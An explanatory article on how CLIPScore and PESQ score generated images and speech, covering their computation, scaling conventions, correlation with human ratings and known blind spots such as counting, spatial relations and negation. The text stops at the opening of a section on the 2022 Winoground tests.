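# CLIPScore and PESQ as evaluation metrics for generated images and speech: what they measure and where they mislead

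## What the two scores are for and how a metric is tested

CLIPScore and PESQ are automatic metrics that score images and speech recordings without human raters. CLIPScore measures how closely an image matches a text, using CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on image and caption pairs to give matching images and texts similar vectors. PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) compares a processed speech recording with the clean original and predicts the rating that telephone listeners would give. Researchers now use both to rank systems that generate images or speech, although neither metric was designed for that purpose.

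For images, the usual task is to judge a generated image against its prompt. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) compared images that four models generated from 1,000 captions in COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, with the original photographs. Crowdworkers rated both from 1 to 5. On how well the image matched the text, the photographs scored highest at 4.78, followed by the models Stable Diffusion at 4.35 and LAFITE at 3.73. CLIPScore ranked these three in the opposite order, with 0.82 for LAFITE, 0.78 for Stable Diffusion and 0.76 for the photographs. The raters also found LAFITE's images the least realistic of all, at 1.77 out of 5.

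The speech case comes from URGENT 2025, a contest in speech enhancement, which means removing noise or other damage from recorded speech. *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing* (Sach, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared thirteen of the systems, one of them purely generative. The generative system scored 1.33 on PESQ, barely above the 1.31 of the untreated noisy recordings. Listeners nevertheless gave it 3.34 out of 5, the second-best rating, while the system with the highest PESQ score (2.61) got 3.12. Even so, the low PESQ score was not simply wrong, because the generative system reproduced the speech sounds of the originals less faithfully than any of the others. Informal listening in German and English confirmed that it often invented speech it could not recover.

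CLIPScore estimates how well an image matches a text. It does not separately measure beauty, realism or originality. PESQ estimates how much worse a recording sounds than the original. It does not check whether the words or the speaker are correct, and the score can fall either because a word is wrong or because the right word is spoken in a slightly different voice. PESQ also cannot measure the naturalness of speech that has no original recording, such as a new sentence produced by a speech synthesiser.

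### From captions and telephone lines to generated output

*CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) introduced a metric for grading machine-written captions of existing photographs. Until then, researchers had mostly counted the words a machine's caption shared with captions written by people, which marks down a good caption for using words the human captions don't. The new metric needs no human captions because it compares CLIP's vector for the photograph with its vector for the caption. Hessel and colleagues recommended it for literal descriptions but advised against it for news photographs, because there it picked the caption people preferred only 65% of the time, compared with 93% for the best word-matching method.

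The same calculation can test an image against a fixed text. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) credits an early version, averaged over a batch of generated images, to the 2021 paper on OpenAI's image generator GLIDE. *TeTIm-Eval* (2022) used CLIP scores alongside human judgement to compare text-to-image models, and *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) still reports a mean CLIP score over 30,000 prompts as standard practice.

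Rix, Hollier and colleagues made PESQ by combining two earlier measures, and the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU-T) approved it in February 2001. According to ITU-T's *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001), its purpose is to predict the quality of narrow-band telephone calls and of speech codecs, the programs that compress speech for transmission. Later work found that PESQ also correlated reasonably well with the quality of speech from common enhancement algorithms, according to Kolbæk's *Single-Microphone Speech Enhancement and Separation Using Deep Learning* (2018). Enhancement researchers could adopt it easily because they usually make their test material by adding noise to clean speech, so they already have the original recording that PESQ needs for comparison.

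Both metrics are popular largely because they are cheaper and faster than human ratings. Otani and colleagues needed 15,000 ratings for their 5,000 images, which cost $750 at five cents per rating and took 30 hours to collect. Hessel and colleagues could score about 4,000 image and caption pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card, so CLIPScore could score the same images in little more than a minute. A program also returns the same score every time, unlike a panel of listeners.

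Researchers also use these metrics out of habit. In *Navigating PESQ*, Torcoli, Halimeh and Habets (2025) counted over 4,600 Google Scholar results for PESQ in 2024 and little more than 100 for POLQA, the ITU standard that replaced it. They attribute this mainly to the many free implementations of PESQ and to its robustness across different kinds of audio. A laboratory that drops PESQ also can no longer compare its results with those published over two decades. Text-to-image papers often use automatic scores without any human evaluation, as did 17 of the 37 that Otani and colleagues surveyed.

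### How people rate, and what they compare with

A mean opinion score (MOS) is the average rating that listeners give a recording, usually from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Most of the scores discussed here come from absolute category rating, in which listeners hear one recording at a time and grade it on its own. In other designs, listeners also hear the original and rate how much worse the processed version is, or they hear two versions and rate which is better and by how much. P.808, the ITU's protocol for running such tests over the internet, specifies at least eight ratings per clip and includes clips with a known answer to catch careless listeners. With such checks, Sach and colleagues initially accepted 82.3% of the work in their English test and only 28.9% in their Japanese one.

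Image researchers have no equivalent standard. *TIFA* (2023) had people answer "Does the image match the text?" on a scale from 1 to 5, while Otani and colleagues asked about the match and about realism separately. Small changes in wording affect how much raters agree. With generic labels on the scale, Otani and colleagues found almost no agreement about the match, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.07 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). More specific questions and labels raised α to 0.26.

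PESQ is a reference-based metric, meaning that it compares the output with a known good version. Speech researchers also call such metrics intrusive. CLIPScore is reference-free, or non-intrusive in speech terminology. It compares the generated image with the prompt because there is no correct picture to compare it with. Learned MOS predictors such as DNSMOS, which are neural networks trained on listener ratings, are also reference-free. Reference-based metrics cannot be used on real noisy recordings, because nobody has a clean version of them.

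The same distinction applies to human listeners. In an absolute category rating test, the listener doesn't hear the original, so they can't know whether a fluent sentence is the one the speaker said. The generative system in URGENT 2025 benefited from this, and DNSMOS ranked it first, apparently for the same reason. A high MOS is good evidence of how a recording sounds but much weaker evidence that its words are correct. Sach and colleagues therefore recommend pairing MOS with a measure of intelligibility or of how closely the speech sounds match the original.

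### Three correlation coefficients

To test a metric, researchers collect human ratings for a set of outputs, run the metric on the same outputs and calculate how closely its scores agree with the ratings. The following invented example has five outputs.

| Output | Mean human rating | Rank by people | Metric score | Rank by metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 1 | 0.78 | 2 |
| B | 3.9 | 2 | 0.82 | 1 |
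| C | 3.2 | 3 | 0.76 | 3 |
| D | 2.5 | 4 | 0.62 | 5 |
| E | 1.8 | 5 | 0.70 | 4 |

Pearson's r measures how near the points lie to a straight line when one plots the scores against the ratings. Here it is 0.73.

Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r calculated on the ranks. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of outputs and d is the difference between an output's two ranks. Here the two ranks differ by one for four of the five outputs and match for the fifth, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.80.

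Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of outputs that the metric ranks in the same order as people do, minus the number it ranks in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Five outputs, A to E, form ten pairs. If the metric agrees with people on eight and reverses two (A with B, D with E), τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60. The variants τ-b and τ-c, which *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) applies to CLIPScore, account for ties and for scales of different lengths.

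The same metric and ratings have produced 0.73, 0.80 and 0.60, so comparing a ρ from one paper with a τ from another is of little use. The coefficients are also sensitive to different faults. If D's metric score were 0.20 instead of 0.62, the ranks would not change, so ρ and τ would stay the same, but r would drop to 0.48.

Hessel and colleagues report τ multiplied by 100. CLIPScore reached 51.2 on one set of expert caption ratings, higher than every earlier metric in their comparison. Ignoring ties, this means CLIPScore put about three-quarters of the pairs in the same order as the experts did.

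### Single outputs and whole systems

Researchers calculate these coefficients at two levels. At the output level, each data point is one image or recording. At the system level, each data point is one system, with its ratings and scores averaged over all its outputs.

Averaging reduces random errors. If a metric is off by half a point on a typical output, and the errors are independent, its average over 100 outputs is off by about 0.05. A metric can therefore compare systems well even if its scores for single recordings are unreliable. *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022), which studied programs that rewrite text in a different style, found r between 0.93 and 0.97 across eight systems but τ between 0.33 and 0.42 on 640 single sentences. Switching from r to τ explains only part of that gap, because in normally distributed data an r of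 0.95 corresponds to a τ of about 0.80.

PESQ also ranks some systems differently from listeners. *Lessons Learned from the URGENT 2024 Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Zhang, Saijo and colleagues, 2025) lists PESQ and listeners' mean opinion scores (MOS) for 21 entries, a baseline system and the noisy input. The entry with the best PESQ came third with listeners, and another came 19th on PESQ but eighth with listeners. The rank correlation (ρ) between the two scores is still about 0.77.

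*Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (Jepsen and Jensen, 2026) compared single utterances instead. Listeners heard two versions of the same sentence and said which they would prefer for everyday listening. Differences in PESQ between the outputs of four enhancement systems correlated with these preferences at only ρ = 0.31, and with whether listeners could tell the versions apart at 0.05. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because the contest ranged from untreated noise to very good systems, whereas Jepsen and Jensen chose four strong ones. Any metric can match listeners' judgments more easily when quality varies widely.

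A metric can also match people's ratings of individual outputs closely but rank two systems wrongly, if it is biased towards one of them. Suppose people rate three outputs of system X at 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0, and three of system Y at 2.2, 3.2 and 4.2. A metric reproduces every rating exactly, except that it adds 0.3 to anything from X. Its correlation with the ratings over the six outputs is r = 0.98, yet its average is 3.3 for X and 3.2 for Y, while people rate Y higher on average. Testing more outputs would not help, because averaging does not remove a constant bias. CLIPScore's high score for LAFITE may reflect this kind of bias. Otani and colleagues point out that LAFITE's training optimised a quantity calculated with CLIP.

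System-level correlations also rest on few data points. Hessel and colleagues found correlations (ρ) of 0.59 and 0.63 with two human measures across twelve captioning systems, and expressed doubts about the test. With twelve points, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.6 runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.87.

A metric with a high ρ can still get individual comparisons wrong. In *How Reliable Are Predicted MOS for Reproducing Human System-Level Preferences*, Kusunoki, Ochiai and colleagues (2026) tested whether six learned MOS predictors gave the same result as listeners, either the same winner or a tie, for every pair of enhancement systems. On the larger of their two datasets, the best predictor reached a ρ of 0.94, but its result differed from the listeners' on about 23% of pairs. Some of these will be near-ties, because picking a winner counts as an error when listeners' average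 scores differ by 0.125 points or less. But papers often need to compare a new system with an old one that it improves on only slightly, and near-ties are common in those comparisons.

### How far people agree with each other

Disagreement among raters limits how high a metric's correlation with their judgments can go. For example, Hessel and colleagues took 250 photographs that had never been online, obtained two machine-generated captions for each, and had three people choose the more accurate one. CLIPScore matched the majority choice 86% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice and 72% for always choosing the shorter caption. Agreement among the people was 93%, so CLIPScore covered 36 of the 43 percentage points between chance and human agreement.

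For ratings on a scale, *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) distinguishes two measures. The correlation between one rater and the average of the others shows how well a typical person does. The reliability of the average rating is higher, because averaging removes much of each person's noise. In *Vision2Code* (2026), a benchmark for turning images into code, a single annotator had a reliability of 0.753 and the average of four had 0.924. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts this gain. If one rating has reliability R, the average of k ratings has reliability kR/(1 + (k − 1)R), so four ratings give 4 × 0.753/(1 + 3 × 0.753) = 0.924.

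Researchers often estimate reliability by randomly splitting each item's ratings into two halves, correlating the halves and correcting the result with that formula. *A Large-Scale Database and Predictive Model of Listener-Rated Ease of Speech Understanding* (2026), on hearing aids, obtained a reliability of 0.89 this way for loud scenes, and its model's correlation with the ratings was also 0.89. The model therefore agreed with the panel about as well as a second panel would. A model could do slightly better than that, because a second panel's ratings would also contain noise. *VIPBench* (2026), on how people recognise voices, treats its reliability of 0.705 as the ceiling for R², the square of the correlation, which allows a correlation of up to 0.84. By the same rule, the ceiling for the hearing-aid model's correlation would be about 0.94.

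The reliability of human ratings depends on the material and on whether they are used to compare systems or single recordings. *MOSNet* (2019) compared the ratings of a random half of its 267 listeners with those of the full group, and found high agreement about systems but less about single utterances. Some of PESQ's weakness on single recordings could therefore come from variation among listeners. That variation is unlikely to explain all of it, because ESTOI, a measure of intelligibility, reached 0.48 on the comparisons where PESQ reached 0.31.

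For images, α was 0.67 for the ratings in *TIFA*. Otani and colleagues obtained 0.48 on COCO captions but only 0.19 on DrawBench, a set of deliberately difficult prompts. A metric's weak correlation with ratings on DrawBench may therefore be due as much to disagreement among the raters as to the metric. In other studies the metric is clearly at fault. In *CROC* (2025), three in-house raters (α = 0.60) outperformed every automatic metric in every category. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) found that CLIP's correlation with human ratings was clearly below the correlation of about 0.7 between one person and another. Readers can tell these cases apart only when a paper reports how well its raters agreed, and none of the 37 papers that Otani and colleagues surveyed did.

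## Computing CLIPScore and reading the number

CLIP's two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, each produce one of the two vectors that CLIPScore compares. The sizes given here are for ViT-B/32, the version of CLIP that Hessel and colleagues used.

### From an image and a text to a score

The program shrinks the image until its shorter side is 224 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224 square. The image encoder cuts this square into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, each 32 pixels wide (hence the "32" in the name). It turns each patch into a vector and passes the 49 vectors through 12 layers, where each vector takes in information from the others. The encoder then outputs a single embedding of 512 numbers.

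For the text, the program puts the words "A photo depicts" in front of the caption or prompt. It then splits the combined text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 49,000, and adds a start marker and an end marker. CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens, including the two markers. That leaves 75 for the text, and *Communication breakdown* (2022) points out that any further tokens have no effect. The text encoder, which also has 12 layers, processes the tokens, and its output at the end marker becomes the text's embedding, which again has 512 numbers.

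The cosine similarity of a text embedding c and an image embedding v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(c, v) = (c · v) / (‖c‖ ‖v‖)

In principle this runs from −1 to 1. The program sets negative values to zero and multiplies by 2.5:

CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

Hessel and colleagues also defined RefCLIPScore, for captioning tests in which people have already written captions for each photograph. These human captions are the references. RefCLIPScore is the harmonic mean of two quantities:

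RefCLIPScore = 2AB / (A + B)

Here A is the CLIPScore of the new caption, and B is the cosine between the new caption and the reference most similar to it, with negative values again set to zero. If the caption has a cosine of 0.278 with the photograph and 0.80 with the nearest reference, then A = 2.5 × 0.278 = 0.695, B = 0.80 and RefCLIPScore = 0.744.

The factor of 2.5 cannot change which of two images has the higher CLIPScore, and Hessel and colleagues introduced it partly to make the numbers easier to read. It does affect rankings by RefCLIPScore, which is the harmonic mean of CLIPScore and a text-text cosine. Text-text cosines are usually much higher than text-image cosines, and a harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller of its two inputs. Without the factor, the image would therefore count for far more than the references, and the example would give 0.41.

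RefCLIPScore is of little use for generated images because the text is the prompt, so B is the same for every image made from that prompt and cannot change how they rank.

### How CLIP learned to match images and texts

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the web. To collect them, it ran 500,000 search queries and took up to 20,000 pairs for each. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, training used batches of 32,768 pairs. For each batch, the program calculated the cosine between every image and every text, about a billion in all, and adjusted the encoders so that each image had its highest cosine with its own text. For image i, the quantity to minimise is

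−log [ exp(cos(cᵢ, vᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(cⱼ, vᵢ)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over all texts in the batch. A matching term compares each text with all the images. The temperature τ sets how much a small difference in cosine counts, and CLIP learned its value during training, down to a minimum of 0.01. Researchers call this contrastive training, because the model learns from the contrast between right and wrong pairs.

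The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability the model assigns to the right text. Suppose τ is 0.01, the right text has a cosine of 0.30 with the image, and each of the 32,767 wrong ones has a cosine of 0.15. The right text then gets a probability of 99%. More training on this image would barely reduce the loss, although the image's cosine with the right text is far below 1.

The same competition determines which details CLIP learns. For a photograph of two cats asleep on a red sofa, most of the competing captions are about things like cars, recipes and beaches, so the word "cats" is nearly enough to identify the right one. Training penalises a wrong number or colour only if the batch happens to contain a caption that differs in just that detail, such as one about three cats on a red sofa. OpenAI deliberately trained CLIP to predict which text as a whole belonged to an image because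 this is easier than predicting the text's exact words.

A badly written caption can therefore still score high. Kornblith, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding image captioning models toward more specific captions*, used a setting that pushes a captioning model towards details that identify the particular image. At moderate strength, the model produced "crested cranes" instead of "birds", and the mean CLIPScore rose from 0.775 to 0.808. CLIPScore was highest at a greater strength, where the captions were clearly less grammatical.

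### Why good matches score so low

Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine between an image and a caption, and nearly all their values lay between zero and about 0.4. This is because CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the embedding space, a separation known as the modality gap. Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, explain that contrastive training pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart, and that the two forces can balance while matching pairs are still far from each other. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes a competing account, in which the two encoders produce separate narrow cones of vectors even before training, and training fails to close the distance. Under either account, the gap does little harm to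 CLIP's ability to find the right caption for an image, because the right caption only has to score higher than the wrong ones.

The documentation for Lightning AI's widely used *CLIP Score* program gives an example of the gap. Two different images of random noise have a cosine of 0.995 with each other, and one such image has a cosine of 0.244 with the text "a photo of a cat". The program multiplies cosines by 100, so the noise scores 24.4 on a scale that the documentation describes as running from 0 to 100. No realistic image scores close to 100.

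For comparison, *LAION-400M* (2021) and *LAION-5B* (2022), which built large public datasets of images and texts from the web, used CLIP to discard pairs that did not match. *LAION-400M* set the minimum cosine at 0.3 after people inspected examples. *LAION-5B* set it at 0.28 for English text, using ViT-B/32. The captioning systems that Kornblith and colleagues compared had CLIPScores between 0.725 and 0.87, which correspond to cosines between 0.29 and 0.35. The 0.244 in the noise example is only a rough guide because it came from a slightly different model, ViT-B/16, but the cosines for meaningless images and good matches may be only about 0.1 apart.

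A cosine of 0.278 therefore does not mean that the image shows 27.8% of what the prompt asked for. Multiplying by 2.5 makes the score look more like a percentage, but it still isn't one. In the worked example in Hessel and colleagues' GitHub repository, two good captions average 0.858 and two worse ones average 0.715. Reading 0.715 as "72% correct" would make the worse captions seem fairly good. Ratios are just as misleading, since an increase from 0.25 to 0.30 does not mean that an image is 20% more faithful.

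### One cosine, several scales

Depending on the software, a cosine of 0.278 may appear as 0.278, 27.8 or 0.695. Lightning AI's program reports 27.8. The PyPI package *CLIP Score for PyTorch* also multiplied by 100 until April 2025, so the same command can print numbers a hundred times smaller after an update. Hugging Face's *clip score*, a script from a text-to-image project, keeps the original backbone and prefix but replaces the factor of 2.5 with 1.

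| Software | Default backbone | Factor | A cosine of 0.278 appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessel and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 2.5 | 0.695 |
| Lightning AI | ViT-L/14 | 100 | 27.8 |
| PyPI, since April 2025 | ViT-B/32 | 1 | 0.278 |
| Hugging Face | ViT-B/32 | 1 | 0.278 |

Papers scale the cosine as inconsistently as the software does. *PAK-UCB Contextual Bandit* (2024), on choosing between generative models, attributes a version with a factor of 100 to Hessel and colleagues, but they used 2.5. *Multimodal Deep Learning* multiplies the cosine by CLIP's logit scale, which is 1/τ and at most 100.

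Readers can usually work out the scale from the size of the numbers. Values between 0.2 and 0.4 are probably plain cosines, values between 20 and 40 are cosines times 100, and values between 0.5 and 1 use the factor of 2.5. The study by Otani and colleagues reports scores of 0.82 for LAFITE and 0.76 for real photographs. These must use the factor of 2.5, so the cosines were about 0.328 and 0.304, a difference of 0.024.

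Sometimes readers can't work out the scaling factor from the reported scores. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), on cultural bias in image generators, reports average CLIPScores between 3.1 and 3.4. Dividing by 2.5 gives a cosine above 1, which is impossible, and dividing by 100 gives about 0.03, far below the value for random noise. The scores may be cosines multiplied by 10, but readers cannot check this.

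### Choices that change the cosine itself

Differences of scale are harmless once the reader knows the factor. Other choices change the cosine, and no conversion can undo them.

The cosine depends heavily on the backbone. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that the DataComp project filtered a large pool of image-text pairs from the web by keeping the 30% with the highest cosines. The cut-off was 0.281 with ViT-B/32 but 0.243 with ViT-L/14, so a cosine of 0.278 would just miss the top 30% with the smaller backbone and fall well within it with the larger one. The gap of 0.038 between the cut-offs is larger than the gap between LAFITE and the photographs. Hessel and colleagues warned that their factor of 2.5 suited only ViT-B/32, because larger models might produce a different spread of cosines.

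Although ViT-L/14's cut-off is lower, scores from larger backbones tend to match human judgments better. In *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning*, the correlation (Kendall's τ, times 100) with expert ratings of captions rose from 51.5 for ViT-B/32 to 53.0 for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and 56.6 for an even larger model from Apple. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* matched 1,521 paintings and drawings with short descriptions of them. ViT-B/32 ranked the correct match first 68% of the time, compared with 81% for ViT-L/14 at a resolution of 336 pixels.

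Some researchers choose the backbone by looking at examples. *Shortcutting Pre-trained Flow Matching Diffusion Models is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) used a CLIP model from the company Jina because OpenAI's models gave the higher score to the worse of two images for "A group of zebras grazing in the grass". That image had green land but no grass. The authors had seen other such cases, but one published pair is weak evidence for preferring Jina's model in general, and in the multilingual comparison a Jina model agreed with people only about as well as OpenAI's ViT-L/14. Researchers who choose a backbone after seeing how it ranks the images under test may also end up, even unintentionally, with the one that favours their own system.

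The prefix "A photo depicts" matters less. Hessel and colleagues found that it slightly improved agreement with human ratings and that "A photo of" also worked well. Their code always adds the prefix, whereas Lightning AI's definition has none. The prefix suits photographs, but it turns a prompt for a watercolour of a harbour into "A photo depicts a watercolour of a harbour", which describes a photograph of a painting. This could favour images that look like photographs over images in the requested style. Leaving the prefix out avoids the problem, as long as it is left out for every system in the comparison.

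Long prompts cause a more serious problem because CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens. If a prompt has 120 tokens, an image can omit everything described in the last third without lowering its score. The long, detailed descriptions that now accompany many images often exceed this limit. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) found that practically all of its long machine-written captions exceeded 77 tokens, and that 22–40% exceeded even the 248-token limit of LongCLIP, a version built for longer text. The newer MetaCLIP 2 still has the 77-token limit, and in *Clipstral* (2026) it truncated 95.5% of the texts in one set of long captions.

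CLIP makes little use of some text even when it fits within the input limit. *Long-CLIP* (2024) gave CLIP increasingly long parts of detailed captions and measured how often it found the right image. Accuracy improved only slowly after about 20 tokens, and the paper concluded that CLIP's effective limit is no higher than that. A score for a 60-token prompt may therefore depend mainly on the prompt's broad subject.

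A software bug can make truncation worse. A user of Lightning AI's program reported on GitHub that the score for one image dropped from 26 to 16 when the caption exceeded the limit. That drop is several times the usual difference between two good systems. The program had cut off the end marker along with the surplus words, and CLIP takes the text's embedding from that marker. Restoring the marker fixed the fault. Another way to handle a long prompt is to summarise it first, as the study of paintings did with its museum descriptions, but the score then measures agreement with the summary.

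Cropping has a similar effect on the image. A 16:9 picture loses 44% of its width when cropped to its central square. If the prompt asks for a lighthouse at the far left, the crop may remove it before CLIP processes the picture. Shrinking also removes detail. A square image 1,024 pixels wide has about 21 times as many pixels as the version CLIP receives, and a hand 100 pixels wide shrinks to 22, less than the width of one patch. Compression and hardware matter much less. Hessel and colleagues warn that saving a JPEG twice can change the score slightly, and their example scored 0.8585 on a CPU and 0.8584 on a GPU.

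OpenAI trained the original CLIP mainly on English, so prompts in other languages need a different model, but the metric need not be worse. The best multilingual model in *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* scored 56.2 on one English test and 54.3 on another, compared with 55.9 and 56.6 for the best English model. Average cosines should not be compared across languages. *LAION-5B* used a multilingual model for image-text pairs in languages other than English and lowered the minimum cosine from 0.28 to 0.26.

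A paper that reports CLIPScore should therefore state the exact backbone and its input resolution, the scaling factor, the prompt prefix, the software and its version, how it cropped the images, and how many prompts exceeded the token limit. It should also give the number of prompts and images and the variation between repeated runs. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* reports much of this in a few lines: OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, cosine similarities multiplied by 100, the number of prompts, and the standard deviation across random seeds.

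### The 2021 tests on captions

The main evidence for CLIPScore comes from captions of photographs. The τ of 51.2 mentioned earlier is from Flickr8K-Expert, a set of 5,664 photograph and caption pairs that experts graded from 1 to 4. SPICE, an established metric that compares the objects and relations in a caption with those in human captions, reached 44.9 with several references per photograph. These two scores are comparable because both treat the three ratings of each pair as separate data points, which is the usual practice. When Hessel and colleagues averaged the three ratings instead, SPICE rose to 52.9, and comparing that figure with CLIPScore's 51.2 would wrongly put SPICE ahead.

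Another test compared original captions with copies that had one noun phrase replaced by a plausible but wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIPScore scored the original caption higher 87.2% of the time. People detect such errors about 92% of the time in a similar task, and the best metric that used four references reached 92.6%.

CLIPScore's performance on the Pascal-50S dataset depends on the type of caption pair being compared. The dataset contains 4,000 pairs, divided equally among four types, with 48 human judgements for each pair.

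| The two captions | How often CLIPScore agreed with the majority |
|---|---|
| Both written by people, one of them wrong for the image | 99.3% |
| One written by a person, one by a program | 96.4% |
| Both written by programs | 70.4% |
| Both written by people, both correct | 56.5% |

CLIPScore is far better at telling a correct caption from a wrong one than at choosing between two correct captions. For two correct captions, it agreed with the human judges 56.5% of the time. With about 1,000 pairs of each type, the margin of error is roughly three percentage points, so this is slightly better than chance. The choice was difficult for every metric, and the best reached only 65.4%. The judges did not see the photograph. They chose the caption closer to another human caption, which favours metrics that also compare captions with human ones. The first version of the paper used a different set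 of judgements, on which CLIPScore reached 60.3% for two correct captions, and Hessel and colleagues later corrected the main table.

CLIPScore also had trouble with news photographs, where it agreed with human judges on the better of two captions 65% of the time, against 93% for the word-matching metric METEOR. About 95% of news captions name a person, a place or an organisation, and often nothing in the picture confirms the name. For a photograph of a room, CLIPScore gave a higher score to "The dining room at Elle Decor", while people preferred a caption mentioning the Junior League of New York, which had organised a tour of the home. Here too, the judges were choosing the caption closer to the published one, which favoured METEOR. CLIPScore did better on descriptions that Twitter users attach to images for blind readers, with a τ of 48.4 against 15 for the best reference-based metric.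 It trailed reference-based metrics on clip art, and it could barely predict which of two playful captions people found more engaging.

### From captions of photographs to generated images

In all these tests CLIPScore compared different texts, usually for the same photograph. When it is used to compare image generators, the prompt stays the same and the images differ. The formula treats image and text alike, but the possible errors are different. Suppose images with crisp edges and bright colours have a cosine 0.02 higher with every text. In a caption test, both captions belong to the same photograph, so both gain 0.02 and the comparison is unaffected. But if one of two image generators tends to produce such images, only that generator gains. Caption comparisons on single photographs cannot reveal this bias, and 0.02 is almost as large as the difference between LAFITE and the real photographs.

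Generated images are also harder to choose between. Competent generators usually include the main objects of a simple prompt, so their images differ in finer details. Choosing between them is more like choosing between two correct captions than rejecting a wrong one. Generated images can have faults that photographs do not, such as a hand with six fingers, and the caption tests included no such faults.

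*Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, Jahara et al., 2024) uses Spearman's ρ to test whether a metric's scores fall as images for the same prompt contain more errors. The test has 165 prompts, each with 4 to 76 images sorted by number of errors. For the prompt "a Christmas tree with lights and a teddy bear", an image without the teddy bear has one error. Some images were generated from deliberately altered prompts, some are stock photographs, and others are genuine failures of image generators.

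CLIPScore averaged 0.71, with 0.75 on the images from altered prompts, 0.69 on the genuine failures and 0.58 on the photographs. It is clearly informative about generated images, and a much more expensive method that asks GPT-4V questions about each image reached only 0.73 on the genuine failures. But an altered prompt usually removes an object or a property, which is the kind of error CLIPScore detects best.

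Saxon and colleagues also measured how well each metric separated images with one more error from those with one fewer. CLIPScore achieved 0.90 out of 1 on the genuine failures, the highest of any metric. This result overstates its accuracy because the statistic measures how little two groups of scores overlap but ignores which group is higher. The groups are also small, averaging about 3.4 images, and with three images in each group, random scores would average about 0.57. Methods that count correct answers to a few questions often give several images the same score, which lowers their result on this measure.

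The same test shows why results on photographs are a poor guide to choosing a backbone. Saxon and colleagues replaced CLIP with ALIGN, a similar model from Google, and kept the rest of the calculation the same. ALIGN did much better than CLIP on photographs (ρ of 0.70 against 0.58) but worse on real failures of image generators (0.63 against 0.69).

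## Checking CLIPScore on literal prompts: objects, counts, relations and culture

A literal prompt names the things the image should show, so people can usually agree on whether an image matches it. Given the prompt "two red cubes to the left of a blue sphere", an image generator might leave out the sphere, draw three cubes, swap the colours or put the cubes on the right. If the prompt ends with "and no green cone", it might draw the cone anyway. CLIPScore usually drops when an object is missing, but it may hardly change for the other errors.

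### Five errors in one prompt

CLIP learned to pick each image's caption out of a batch of 32,768, and the objects in a picture are the best clue to its caption. An image without the sphere therefore tends to score lower. But CLIP describes the whole image with one embedding, and *RA-ClipScore* (Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2026) points out that it discards the vectors for individual patches, which hold the local detail. If two red cubes fill most of the picture, leaving out a small sphere in the corner may barely change the embedding, so the score may drop only slightly.

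Counting is harder for CLIP because few of its training batches contained captions that differed only in a number. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve metrics with human ratings. CLIPScore did worst on prompts about numbers, with a correlation (ρ) of 0.22.

If the prompt is "two red cubes and a blue sphere", an image of two blue cubes and a red sphere still contains everything the individual words describe. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested whether CLIP detects such swaps in computer-made scenes. For each image, CLIP chose between the right caption and a copy with the objects' attributes, such as their colours, swapped. It was right 56%, 51% and 50% of the time on three datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

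The embeddings do contain the missing information. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read an object's colour from an embedding alone. On the first of their datasets, it was right 96% of the time for images and 100% for texts, compared with 12% for guessing. The problem arises when the two embeddings are compared, because a cosine counts only what two vectors share along the same directions. If "the cube is red" lies along one direction in image embeddings and another in text embeddings, it adds nothing to the score.

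Moving the cubes to the right of the sphere changes their position but not the objects or their colours. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested CLIP on photographs that each came with two captions, such as "the dog is behind the tree" and "the tree is behind the dog". CLIP chose the correct caption for only 56% of spatial relations. One likely reason is that CLIP's image encoder keeps spatial information in its middle layers but loses much of it in the last one, according to earlier work that Lu and colleagues cite.

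When a prompt contains a negation, an image that contradicts it could even score higher than one that matches it. Web captions mostly describe what is in a picture, so the words "green cone" usually appear with a green cone. The embedding of a prompt with "no green cone" may therefore be closer to images with a cone than to images without one. Lu et al. and Koishigarina et al. both list negation among CLIP's known weaknesses.

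### The 2022 tests and later versions of CLIP

Researchers have known about most of these weaknesses since 2022. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 sets, each with two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order. One set shows a tree inside a shopping cart and a shopping cart inside a tree. A model passes a set only if it matches both photographs and captions correctly.

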